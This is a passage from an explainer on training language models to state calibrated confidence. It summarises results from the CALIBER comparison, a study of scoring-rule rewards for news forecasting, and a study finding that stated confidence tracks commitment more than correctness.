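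Recalibration with a strictly increasing function can't change how answers rank by confidence, but this kind of training can, because it changes the model that produces the confidence figures. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of it on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, using only mathematics problems for training. In the paper's own method, also called CALIBER, the model states its confidence before and after reasoning. Training matches the first figure to the share of the model's sampled answers to the question that are right, and the second to whether the particular answer is right. The table shows results for the larger model, using the figure stated after reasoning for CALIBER.

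| Training | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.137 | 0.609 | 0.298 | 0.597 | 0.887 | 0.583 |
| Correctness only | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.418 | 0.509 | 0.942 | 0.506 |
| RLCR | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.144 | 0.808 | 0.437 | 0.670 |
| COREA-lite | 0.039 | 0.787 | 0.183 | 0.868 | 0.492 | 0.683 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.183 | 0.495 | 0.756 | 0.487 |
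| DCPO-lite | 0.027 | 0.811 | 0.119 | 0.839 | 0.374 | 0.599 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.111 | 0.857 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

Training on correctness alone raised the model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 53% to 57%, but made its stated confidence practically useless for finding its errors.

CoCA-lite and CALIBER had almost the same ECE on mathematics, but CoCA-lite's AUROC was close to chance. Its Brier score was 0.143, about what it would have got if it had always stated 83% confidence, which was its accuracy, so its resolution was close to zero. CALIBER's Brier score of 0.115 implies a resolution of at least 0.035. In CoCA-lite, the model states its confidence only before it reasons, when it has no particular answer to assess.

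The TriviaQA results are the most relevant to factual knowledge. CALIBER raised AUROC from 0.597 to 0.857, although the model can hardly have learned from mathematics problems which of its trivia answers were right. The starting model probably already had much of this information but did not use it when stating its confidence. Some of the gain may come from recognising hard questions rather than wrong answers to them.

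On SimpleQA, the larger model answered only about 5% of questions correctly, and no method had both the best calibration and the best discrimination. DCPO-lite had a lower ECE than CALIBER but a clearly lower AUROC. For the smaller model, CALIBER was better than DCPO-lite only in calibration, with an ECE of 0.296 compared with 0.540, while both had an AUROC of 0.669.

Even the best Brier score on SimpleQA, 0.163, was much worse than the 0.048 a model would get by stating 5% confidence every time. After training on mathematics, the models were still overconfident about obscure facts.

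### Which scoring rule to use as the reward

In theory, any strictly proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice. They trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, using five rules as rewards, and tested it on 965 others. The model saw only news from before a cutoff date. Every version forecast the same events, so differences in the base rate can't explain the results.

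| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The Brier-trained model had the best AUROC, and the log-trained model had the lowest calibration error. The worst of the five rewards, Beta(8,8), is strictly proper too, but it gives most weight to probabilities near 50%, so the reward is nearly the same whether the model gives an unlikely event a probability of 5% or 15%.

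Each result in the table comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each, the average AUROC was 0.7395 for both, so the Brier-trained model's lead in discrimination disappeared. The log-trained models still had a lower average ECE, at 0.043 compared with 0.066 for the Brier-trained models. Compared with the starting model, training with either reward improved AUROC by only about 0.015 but cut ECE by 40% or more.

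A separate analysis estimated how much of the improvement in the Brier score came from lower bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), less random noise, and more information about the outcome. In the original runs, the Brier-trained model gained 3.7 percentage points from information and 0.4 from lower noise, while the log-trained model gained 1.3 and 2.6. The Brier-trained models also had more information and more noise in the repeated runs. The extra information and extra noise may have cancelled out in AUROC, which would explain why the averages were the same.

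### Confidence and commitment

Stated confidence may also reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight post-trained models in two stages. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing there would be a second stage. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

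Kumaran measured how well the first-stage confidence predicted this choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was right. For stated confidence, AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. In the four models that did not reason before answering, token probabilities were also better than stated confidence at identifying right answers, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68.

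The gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence contains anything unrelated to truth. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence is above some threshold, that confidence will predict very well whether it answers, even if it is only a noisy estimate of the chance of being right.

To check this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. Across the four models, each tested on two sets of questions, the remainder of the verbal confidence ratings still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a willingness to stand by an answer largely regardless of whether it is right. The argument is weaker for models that reason before answering, because their token probabilities are a poorer measure of the evidence for an answer. In four of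 seven comparisons, their stated confidence was better than those probabilities at identifying right answers.

The internal states of Gemma 4 31B showed a similar pattern. Immediately after the model answered, before the second prompt, a classifier could predict its later choice from these states with an AUROC of about 0.94. A classifier trained to predict whether the answer was right reached only about 0.66. The choice was still somewhat related to correctness, since all eight models declined more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

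Post-training that teaches a model to stand by its answers could therefore raise its stated confidence without making the answers more likely to be right. Kumaran did not test models without post-training, so the study can't show whether post-training has this effect.
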